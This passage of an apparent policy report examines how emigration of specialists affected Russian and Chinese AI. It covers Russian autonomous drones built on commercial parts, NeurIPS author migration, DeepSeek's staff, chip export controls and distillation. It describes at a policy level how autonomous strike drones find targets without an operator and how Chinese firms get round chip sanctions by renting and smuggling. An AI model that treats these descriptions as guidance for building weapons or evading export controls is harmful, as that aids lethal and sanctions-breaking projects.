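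The most advanced example is the V2U, a drone that carries a warhead of up to three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. It contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and similar devices, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that detects objects in images. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment, which is strong evidence that they find their targets without an operator.

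CSIS also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because V2Us recovered a month later still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. The drones also appear to recognise one another by wing markings and to fly in formation without radio contact, though CSIS infers this from their behaviour.

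Manufacturers' claims are less reliable evidence than captured hardware. The drone maker ZALA Aero says its Lancet drone has hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one such strike thought a human had steered the final approach. ZALA is still a good example of adapting civilian software cheaply, since its military drones appear to run the same AI program it sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires.

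Volunteers developed another successful drone, the Molniya. Civilian engineers built the first ones from foam and plywood in garage workshops, and the state paid for mass production after the design proved itself in combat. An operator chooses the target. If jamming then breaks the connection, a simple vision program keeps the drone pointed at a moving, high-contrast object, though it cannot distinguish a tank from a lorry. The basic model cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

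Kronshtadt, a private company that depended on state contracts, did far worse than the Molniya's builders. From 2021 it promised swarms of drones that would divide tasks among themselves, but CSIS found no sign that it ever fielded one. By August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS blames its dependence on the state, foreign parts, bureaucracy and long development cycles. Both Kronshtadt and the Molniya's builders worked in Russia after the exodus, so the exodus doesn't explain the difference between them unless Kronshtadt lost an unusual number of staff.

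Russian drones depend heavily on foreign parts. CSIS examined 705 components relevant to AI from captured drones: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. These figures reflect where the manufacturers are headquartered, not who shipped the parts to Russia, and CSIS identifies China as the main route by which restricted electronics arrive. Most of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics, and smuggling enough of them for drones is much easier than obtaining tens of thousands of data-centre chips.

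According to CSIS, Russian developers also build applications for the government and armed forces on top of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. Russia can therefore use a large model to sort documents or analyse stolen data without training one itself.

### Did the loss of specialists hold back drones?

Russian drones improved quickly in the years after the exodus. If a lack of specialists were the main obstacle to Russian AI, drones should have suffered along with language models. Their progress suggests that the shortage of chips matters more, but drones and language models differ in more than the computing power they need.

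| | Large language models | Drone autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips | One small processor per drone |
| Supply under sanctions | Grey imports have collapsed | Commercial parts still arrive |
| Software | Mostly Qwen, apart from GigaChat | Free networks and simple vision programs |
| Data and testing | Text and user feedback | Battlefield footage and daily combat |
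| Main skills | Running large experiments and training runs | Adapting software, electronics, flight testing |
| Result | Well behind the United States and China | Autonomous weapons in combat |

An obvious problem with the comparison is that the skills differ. An engineer who can fit YOLOv5 into a drone may not know how to train a large language model, and the job does not require it. Russia's progress in drones therefore does not show that it replaced the researchers who left, because drone development may never have required them.

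The war also gave drone builders an urgent purpose, a customer who would try almost anything, and new footage from the front every day, none of which chatbot developers had. Although the invasion drove some engineers abroad, it persuaded others to build weapons. In 2022 the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel, which began as a small group of drone engineers with a training course for operators and now has centres in about 20 Russian cities.

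The emigrants were unlikely recruits for military work. Most IT workers in the OutRush survey of emigrants gave political disagreement as a reason for leaving, and people who oppose a war rarely volunteer to build drones for it. The state therefore probably lost fewer future weapons engineers than the number of departures suggests. Some of those who left might have done military work reluctantly if they had stayed, for money or to avoid the front, but nobody knows how many.

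Despite its fast progress, Russia may have lost something to the exodus. With more engineers, it might have fielded the V2U a year earlier or made Kronshtadt's swarms work. The government's national drone project lists a lack of trained technical staff as a structural bottleneck, and its draft strategy expects demand for nearly a million drone specialists by 2030. But most of these would be operators, technicians and other applied specialists rather than engineers or programmers. The shortage is mainly of people Russia can train in months, and it would exist even if no AI researcher had emigrated.

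The drone evidence indicates only that losing specialists did not stop Russia from fielding useful autonomous weapons when it could copy the software and buy the parts. It is not known how much better those weapons would have been if the specialists had stayed, or how Russia would manage with a military system that needed original research.

#### Training replacements

Russia plans to make up for lost specialists by training more. Its national AI strategy aims to raise the number of AI graduates from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500 a year by 2030, according to CSIS. This fivefold increase would require annual growth of about 23%. Even if universities reach the target, they may do so partly by relabelling existing degrees or lowering standards.

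Newly trained engineers could be useful in drone workshops almost immediately, since much of the work is adapting existing software. They would take longer to replace experienced language-model researchers, who learn by running large experiments, because Russia has few chips to run them on. New researchers also need good teachers, as German mathematics students did in the 1930s, and emigration has hit Russian computer science harder than most fields. The best graduates will be able to earn several times as much abroad, as their predecessors could, so some of the 15,500 will probably emigrate too.

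## Where Chinese AI researchers train, work and return

Chinese laboratories now release models that come close to the leading American ones, although many observers had expected emigration to hold China back. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* warned that China's spending on AI might not bring lasting leadership while so many of its scientists worked in the United States. The Chinese government shared the worry and promised in its 2017 AI strategy to lure top scientists home with better pay.

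### Counting authors at NeurIPS

The usual source on where AI researchers come from is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank, MacroPolo, launched in 2020. MacroPolo sampled researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference and recorded where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. It called them roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate. The label is loose because many good researchers never submit a paper there.

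The tracker uses the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. This works well for most people but misclassifies some. Li Fei-Fei, a pioneer of image recognition, spent her childhood in Sichuan but would count as American because she took her first degree at Princeton. The tracker will miss more emigrants like her as more Chinese families pay for a foreign first degree. The method still matches the usual idea of brain drain, which concerns the country that trained the emigrant. Current graduate students count as working where they study.

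MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, did the count for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang repeated it for 2025 in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in September 2026.

| NeurIPS conference | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree | 29% | 47% | 57% |
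| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 and 2022 figures come from MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and from Sheehan and Zhuang's article, except for the 57% for 2022, which comes from the Carnegie count. Ma and Yang put the American share in 2022 at 46% rather than 42%, so differences of a few points mean little.

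The 2025 count covers more than 10,000 of that year's 25,677 authors, whereas the first covered only 675. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the career histories came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, where researchers enter their own histories. If Chinese students fill in their profiles more carefully than Google engineers do, the Chinese share is too high.

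A separate count suggests that any such error is modest. In March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. About half had taken their first degree in China, and 68% of that group were in China at the time of the count. Of all the authors, 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

Both counts may still overstate China's share of the best researchers. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and Chinese companies publish more of their work than American ones do. Many of the strongest researchers in America have also joined laboratories that publish little.

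#### More emigrants, and many more who stayed

Emigrants from China made up almost the same fraction of NeurIPS authors in 2019, 2022 and 2025. Multiplying the share of authors with a Chinese first degree by the share of them working abroad gives 19%, 20% and 18% of all authors in those years. Since the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, the number of these emigrants has probably almost quadrupled. The rise from 34% to 69% is therefore not evidence that Chinese researchers stopped emigrating.

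Over the same period, the number of Chinese-trained authors working in China grew about sixteenfold. Some of this growth reflects people who would once have left, but some must also come from researchers already in China who began submitting papers to NeurIPS. This raises the share who "stay" even if nobody changes their plans about leaving.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also reports that China had a "net loss" of 1,729 researchers in 2025, while the United States gained 2,145. These figures reflect moves made over whole careers rather than in a single year, since they roughly match the difference between how many people in the sample took a first degree in each country and how many work there now. By this measure, China is still a large exporter of talent. For every American-trained researcher in China, there are 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States, down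 from 46 in 2022.

### A hundred researchers in America, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 2019 sample to find out whether individual researchers had returned to China, because samples from successive conferences contain different people. That sample included 100 researchers who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

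Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. More than half of the company employees were at the largest technology firms, such as Google and Nvidia. The other 13 left over six years, a rate of about 2.3% a year. Because the sample is only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but even 79% would rule out a mass return. Historically, a similar share of Chinese students who came to America for doctorates, around 90%, have stayed long term.

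The follow-up covers only researchers who had reached an American institution and published at a leading conference by 2019, so it provides little information about new graduates. Sheehan and Zhuang would still have found 87 even if every Chinese graduate had stopped coming to America in 2020. They suspect that the United States is losing ground with new graduates, because a growing number of talented researchers seem never to leave China.

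According to The Economist, 28% of Chinese-trained authors with a graduate degree from abroad were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The other 72% were still abroad. Since 32% of all Chinese-trained authors worked outside China, those with foreign graduate degrees made up at most 44% of the total, and returnees at most 12%. At least 56% were therefore in China without a foreign graduate degree, outnumbering returnees by more than four to one.

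The 28% is not directly comparable with the ten in 100 who returned in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, because it includes people who studied in Europe or elsewhere in Asia and many who graduated recently. It is also probably too high, because returnees who join Chinese universities keep publishing, while some of those who stay in America join private laboratories and stop. The follow-up avoids this problem by searching for each person whether or not they still published. Its result is closer to the five-year return rate of 6.9% that Varga and colleagues found among Chinese software developers on GitHub.

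### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

The names on DeepSeek's technical papers are a better guide to who builds large models than the names on conference papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) studied the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. It matched their names to profiles in OpenAlex, the research index that Ding used for Russia, and traced each person's employers and universities through the addresses on their publications.

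The June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds two more papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model, and raises the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with a known affiliation, 145, or 53.5%, had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. The other 85 had no affiliation on record, so the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

The 31 people who contributed to all of the first five papers also contributed to both of the later ones. If the laboratory had lost senior staff to foreign rivals, some of these names would normally be missing from the later papers, although a paper can credit people who have since left.

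Some people on these lists are not researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors, including 30 who prepared data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. Staff in such jobs have rarely held research posts abroad, so counting them may raise the share of authors who never left China.

A bigger problem is that OpenAlex has probably confused some people who share a name, which is easy to do with Chinese names in Latin letters. The 2025 study lists an American institution as the latest affiliation for 15 authors. These institutions include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, whose staff seem unlikely to be building DeepSeek's models. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known for a career spent in China. Such errors give people foreign affiliations they never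 had, which makes DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are.

This may explain why sources disagree about the core team's foreign experience. In the update, only ten of the 31 core team members had purely Chinese records, which suggests that foreign experience was common among them. But according to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. Both could be right if the foreign affiliations were exchange visits or short jobs. Of the 49 authors with an American affiliation in the first study, 31 had it for only one year. Some of the other affiliations may belong to namesakes.

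#### DeepSeek authors who trained in America

By 2026, 80 of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had at some point been affiliated with an American institution, and these 80 averaged 4,108 citations. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had returned to China. Johnston and Zegart found that people who stayed longer in the United States were no less likely to go back.

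Among all authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The sample consists of people who worked on DeepSeek's models, so it includes the returnees DeepSeek hired and omits the thousands of Chinese graduates who went to work for Google. The figure is therefore not a return rate. A similar study of Google's authors would find that most Chinese researchers stay in America. Estimating how many emigrants return requires a sample of emigrants. Sheehan and Zhuang used one and found that one in ten returned.

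Misattributed papers could also distort the citation averages. If OpenAlex has credited a DeepSeek engineer with the papers of a senior doctor at an American hospital, that one error could add thousands of citations to the average for the American-trained group. Such errors affect medians less. In the first study the median author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the researchers credited on an OpenAI document about its o1 model. The median for DeepSeek's core team was 501, so these researchers were evidently not beginners, wherever they had trained.

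Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes China's frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country. That fits the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, but not the people behind some of DeepSeek's strongest competitors.

### The researchers who came back

Yang Zhilin is the best-known returnee. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at the AI laboratories of Facebook and Google, and co-wrote two influential papers on language models. When his supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive offered Yang a job in Apple's Beijing office, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article. Yang founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company raised money at a valuation of $35 billion in the summer of 2026, and its Kimi models are among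 the strongest Chinese rivals to American models.

Other returnees have joined large companies. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years to lead research on AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same year, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat.

Yang was one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Two of the ten founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. So a return rate of 10% understates what China gained, because a few returnees can direct the work of many people who never left, as Qian Xuesen did in the 1950s. But all ten had published at NeurIPS before they went home, and returnees in general are unlikely to be as good.

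Figures on returning students and scientists in all fields are much larger but less informative about AI. China's education ministry counted 570,600 students who went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 who came back, across all subjects. Most of the returnees had presumably gone for a degree and always meant to come back. Sheehan and Zhuang cite studies that found a sharp rise since about 2018 in the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States, across many fields. AI seems to be an exception, perhaps because American AI companies pay so well. Lists such as the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026), which includes a Nobel laureate, show that China can attract eminent people but not how often it does.

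#### Pull and push

Chinese researchers have more reason to work at home than they did ten years ago, when few laboratories there did leading research. They can now train large models in China, working in their own language. The Qiming Plan, a state recruitment scheme, also offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Shenzhen gives returning founders up to a million yuan. These sums are small compared with what American laboratories pay their top researchers, so they probably matter most to young academics and people starting companies. Chinese AI and chip firms also give engineers shares to retain them.

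Some returnees gain standing they would not have in America. Guo Yichen, a founder with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard, said investors in China valued his background more than those in Silicon Valley would. He has only partly returned, since he set up his company in Singapore and spends half his time in Beijing. Others go home for their families. A researcher who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then joined the Chinese AI company Zhipu said on a podcast that he had returned for his wife.

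Other researchers leave America, or never go there, because it has become less welcoming. After 2018, many began to worry about visa delays and prosecutions of Chinese scientists. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked about its researchers' links to China.

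The timing of the change suggests which causes mattered most. The share of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors working in China rose by 23 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and by 12 points over the next three years. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, so the jobs they created cannot explain the larger, earlier rise. That rise coincided with the visa disputes, the pandemic's travel restrictions and the growth of Chinese graduate schools. Pay and interesting work at Chinese companies are more plausible reasons for the later increase and for the return of people like Yao and Wu.

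Early-career researchers who had moved back to China complained to The Economist of long hours and fierce competition there, and some still thought America was the better place for research. On balance, though, they preferred the job market at home and being near their families. These advantages could weaken. According to 凤凰网, some founders of Guo's age have already given up their companies to join large firms, which offer steady pay and plentiful computing power.

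### What China would gain if everyone returned

Chinese laboratories might lead in AI today if the Chinese researchers in America had worked at home. Alternatively, their emigration may do China little harm, because China trains so many researchers and some of the best emigrants return with foreign experience.

In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that if every researcher of Chinese origin in the United States went home, China would more than double its number of top researchers and America would lose 29% of its own. In The Economist's figures for 2025, Chinese organisations employed 37% of NeurIPS authors and American ones 32%, and about 35% of those at American institutions had a first degree from China. On these figures, if they all went home, China's total would grow by about 30% and America's would shrink by about 35%. China would gain proportionally much less than in 2019 because so many more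 researchers already work there, while America would lose a slightly larger share.

These calculations count all researchers equally, which probably understates China's loss. In the 2022 tracker, the United States was still by far the leading workplace for the top 2% of AI researchers. Half the members of the "superintelligence" laboratory that Meta set up in 2025 were from China, according to a leaked staff list. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

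China has lost some researchers whom new graduates may not replace, such as He Kaiming. He studied at Tsinghua and took his doctorate in Hong Kong. Then, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Their article on it is the most cited research paper of this century by *Nature*'s count, as reported in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind.

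But China might not have been better off keeping such people at home from the start. Yang learned part of his trade at Carnegie Mellon and at two American companies, with some of the most influential people in the field. If he had stayed in Beijing after 2015, he might have become a less capable founder. China would have gained most if its students had trained abroad and then all returned, but no government could have counted on that.

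#### The supply at home

China's best protection against emigration is the number of people it trains. It awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. Chinese universities have added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China also produces more doctorates in AI-related subjects than the United States, and that the number is growing faster in China.

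China's large pool of graduates includes many strong researchers. Nine of the ten universities that taught the most NeurIPS 2025 authors as undergraduates are Chinese. Tsinghua taught 4% of those authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university.

The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. These totals overstate China's lead in experienced researchers, because students make up 47% of researchers in China, compared with about 30% in the West. Without students, the ratio would be about 2.8 to one. But the students will gain experience if enough capable people stay in China to teach them.

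China has so far avoided the loss of teachers that did lasting harm in Germany. Its strongest departments kept growing while thousands of their graduates left, and half of the returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample became professors. DeepSeek's home-trained researchers are good evidence that Chinese universities and companies can now teach most of the skills needed to build a model close to the frontier.

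China therefore seems able to stay close behind the leaders despite this loss. It is much harder to say whether the loss has kept China from overtaking them. Chinese laboratories are also short of advanced chips, and if that is their main limit, 30% more researchers would add little. If chips became plentiful, the few hundred Chinese researchers at the top American laboratories would matter far more to China than they do now.

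## Chips and data as limits on Chinese AI

Since October 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia and other companies from selling China their best AI chips. It also restricts the machines that make such chips and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep a chip busy. China's shortage is still much milder than Russia's, because China makes chips itself and has found several ways around the controls.

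Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia processors could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smuggling appears to be smaller in scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

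On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at stopping Chinese firms from renting US AI chips. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule targets data centres that serve other companies (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The department says the rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. The rule is too recent to have had much effect on Chinese laboratories.

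The United States has also moved to loosen its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

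### The size of the compute gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this measure to one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site's computers could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably there.

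The Chinese data centre at Horinger has an estimated capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

The gap in total computing power between the United States and China is narrower than the gap between their largest sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That ratio of about seven to one somewhat overstates China's disadvantage, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian.

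Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and Nvidia's current chips are far faster than the H100. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and less than the computing power Chinese companies reportedly rent abroad.

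Memory currently limits Huawei's chip production. About 430,000 of this year's chips contain foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make, so it has shelved its plans to sell them abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

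Ascend chips are also harder to use than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. It could improve quickly if Chinese laboratories have to use it every day and report what breaks.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

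DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributes China's AI gap with the US to a shortage of chips and money rather than talent. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, minutes leaked in July 2026 from his meeting with investors quote him as saying that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". He added that every difference in talent, models and applications came down to computing power.

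Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified them. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors, which suggests that at least some of the material is genuine. The material is also consistent with 2024 comments by Liang, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

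By 2026 money had become a problem too. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. The largest American models use roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, about ten times as many as the best Chinese ones. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent everything it had just raised, about $7 billion, on computing power. So DeepSeek would still be well behind even if the United States lifted its export controls.

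ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which is also based on the minutes, says Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 8,000 H100s by Epoch AI's measure. Liang reportedly said that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presumably meant Nvidia chips that the American rules forbid.

A founder raising money to buy chips has an obvious incentive to blame chips rather than tell investors that his staff are not good enough. But he is not the only one to call chips the problem. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that other Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of catching up.

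In answers published by the newsletter The Low Down, Liang said the shortage of AI staff would end in two or three years, as earlier shortages of web developers and server engineers had. He was asked about the engineers ordinary companies need, and his prediction is plausible for them, but it is weak evidence about the few people who can direct a frontier project.

### How far Chinese models lag

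The best Chinese models trail the best closed models by months, though a laboratory this short of chips might be expected to trail by years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

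Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI has its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, some public and some private.

| What the estimate compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
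|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate for itself | 12 to 18 months |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that the shortest estimates of the lag may be too low. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, which can raise its score. According to a summary on the site 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks open-model laboratories are very good at keeping pace on well-known tests, but that closed models with similar scores tend to be more robust and useful. Raschka also points out that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models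 they kept private.

The cybersecurity figure has a different weakness, which is that a low score can reflect the developer's choice instead of a lack of skill. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro later that month and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### Why the lag is so short

DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to lag the leading laboratories by less than a rough calculation from computing power would suggest. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of AI computing power added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the leaders' total grows at that rate, they had as much as DeepSeek has now a little over three years ago. If their total grows fourfold a year, they had that much just over two years ago. Yet DeepSeek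 puts its own lag at a year to eighteen months, and Moonshot's appears to be shorter.

Skill is part of the explanation. Liang told investors that American companies take efficiency less seriously because they don't have to. Amazon's results support him. The company can buy any chip it can pay for, but its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Having plenty of chips evidently does not guarantee a good model, though Amazon may not have given Ergo its best people or its largest machines.

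This fits the finding that most of DeepSeek's authors with a known career history had never worked outside China. The researchers who stayed, together with a few returnees such as Moonshot's founder, are good enough to get a lot out of scarce hardware. Their success with so few chips also counts against the lowest estimates of the elasticity of substitution, under which no amount of talent could make up for the shortage.

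Some of the catching up requires no unusual skill. A follower in 2026 has as many chips as a leader had in 2023 but knows much better how to use them, because it can draw on three years of published research. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* similarly argues that open-source models narrow the information gap. Chinese emigrants in America wrote some of the published research, so China gets part of their work for free. A follower can also skip ideas that the leaders tried and dropped.

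#### Distillation

The most disputed explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves computing power and, even more, the cost of paying experts to write example answers. American companies forbid rivals to do this with their models and try to detect and block the accounts involved.

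Accusations against Chinese laboratories multiplied in the autumn of 2026. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, lists a joint intervention by three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI), new complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation. After Anthropic and others strengthened their defences, Chinese laboratories released no major flagship model for about two months, which many people took as a confession.

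Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model copied existing ones and attributes the improvement to original changes in the model's design. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better still, although Moonshot built it after the defences were in place, and calls this the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

It is a reasonable argument against "entirely", but a laboratory can invent a new design and still train it partly on a rival's answers. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training, where distilled answers are most useful, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. The defences may also fail to block all distillation. No public evidence shows what share of the improvement came from distillation, so the short lag gives only an upper limit on what Chinese researchers achieved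 unaided.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, reduces a laboratory's need for skilled researchers as well as chips, so it can offset some of the talent lost to emigration. But the laboratory will struggle to surpass the model it is copying, and it loses this help whenever that model's owner finds a way to block its access.

The compute gap may also be smaller than it looks. American companies use much of their hardware to serve customers, and Chinese laboratories train on rented and smuggled chips that national totals do not include. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert was surprised that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their makers use for training and research.

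### Surveillance data and facial recognition

Data could in principle make up for some of China's shortage of chips and talent. An authoritarian state films its citizens on a scale that no private company could, and it can share the recordings with whomever it likes. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether access to such data helps Chinese facial-recognition companies.

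Chinese police forces buy facial-recognition software from private firms. The firms get access to video from police street cameras to build and improve the software. They can then reuse the footage, or algorithms trained on it, in products for shops, banks or office buildings.

A police contract brings a firm money, prestige and political connections as well as data, so the effect of the data is hard to isolate. Beraja and colleagues did this by using the fact that some police forces have far more cameras than others. They collected public-security contracts and official software registrations, and sorted the software into government and commercial products by its description. Then they compared how firms' output changed after contracts with camera-rich and camera-poor forces. Both groups had won police contracts, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the data.

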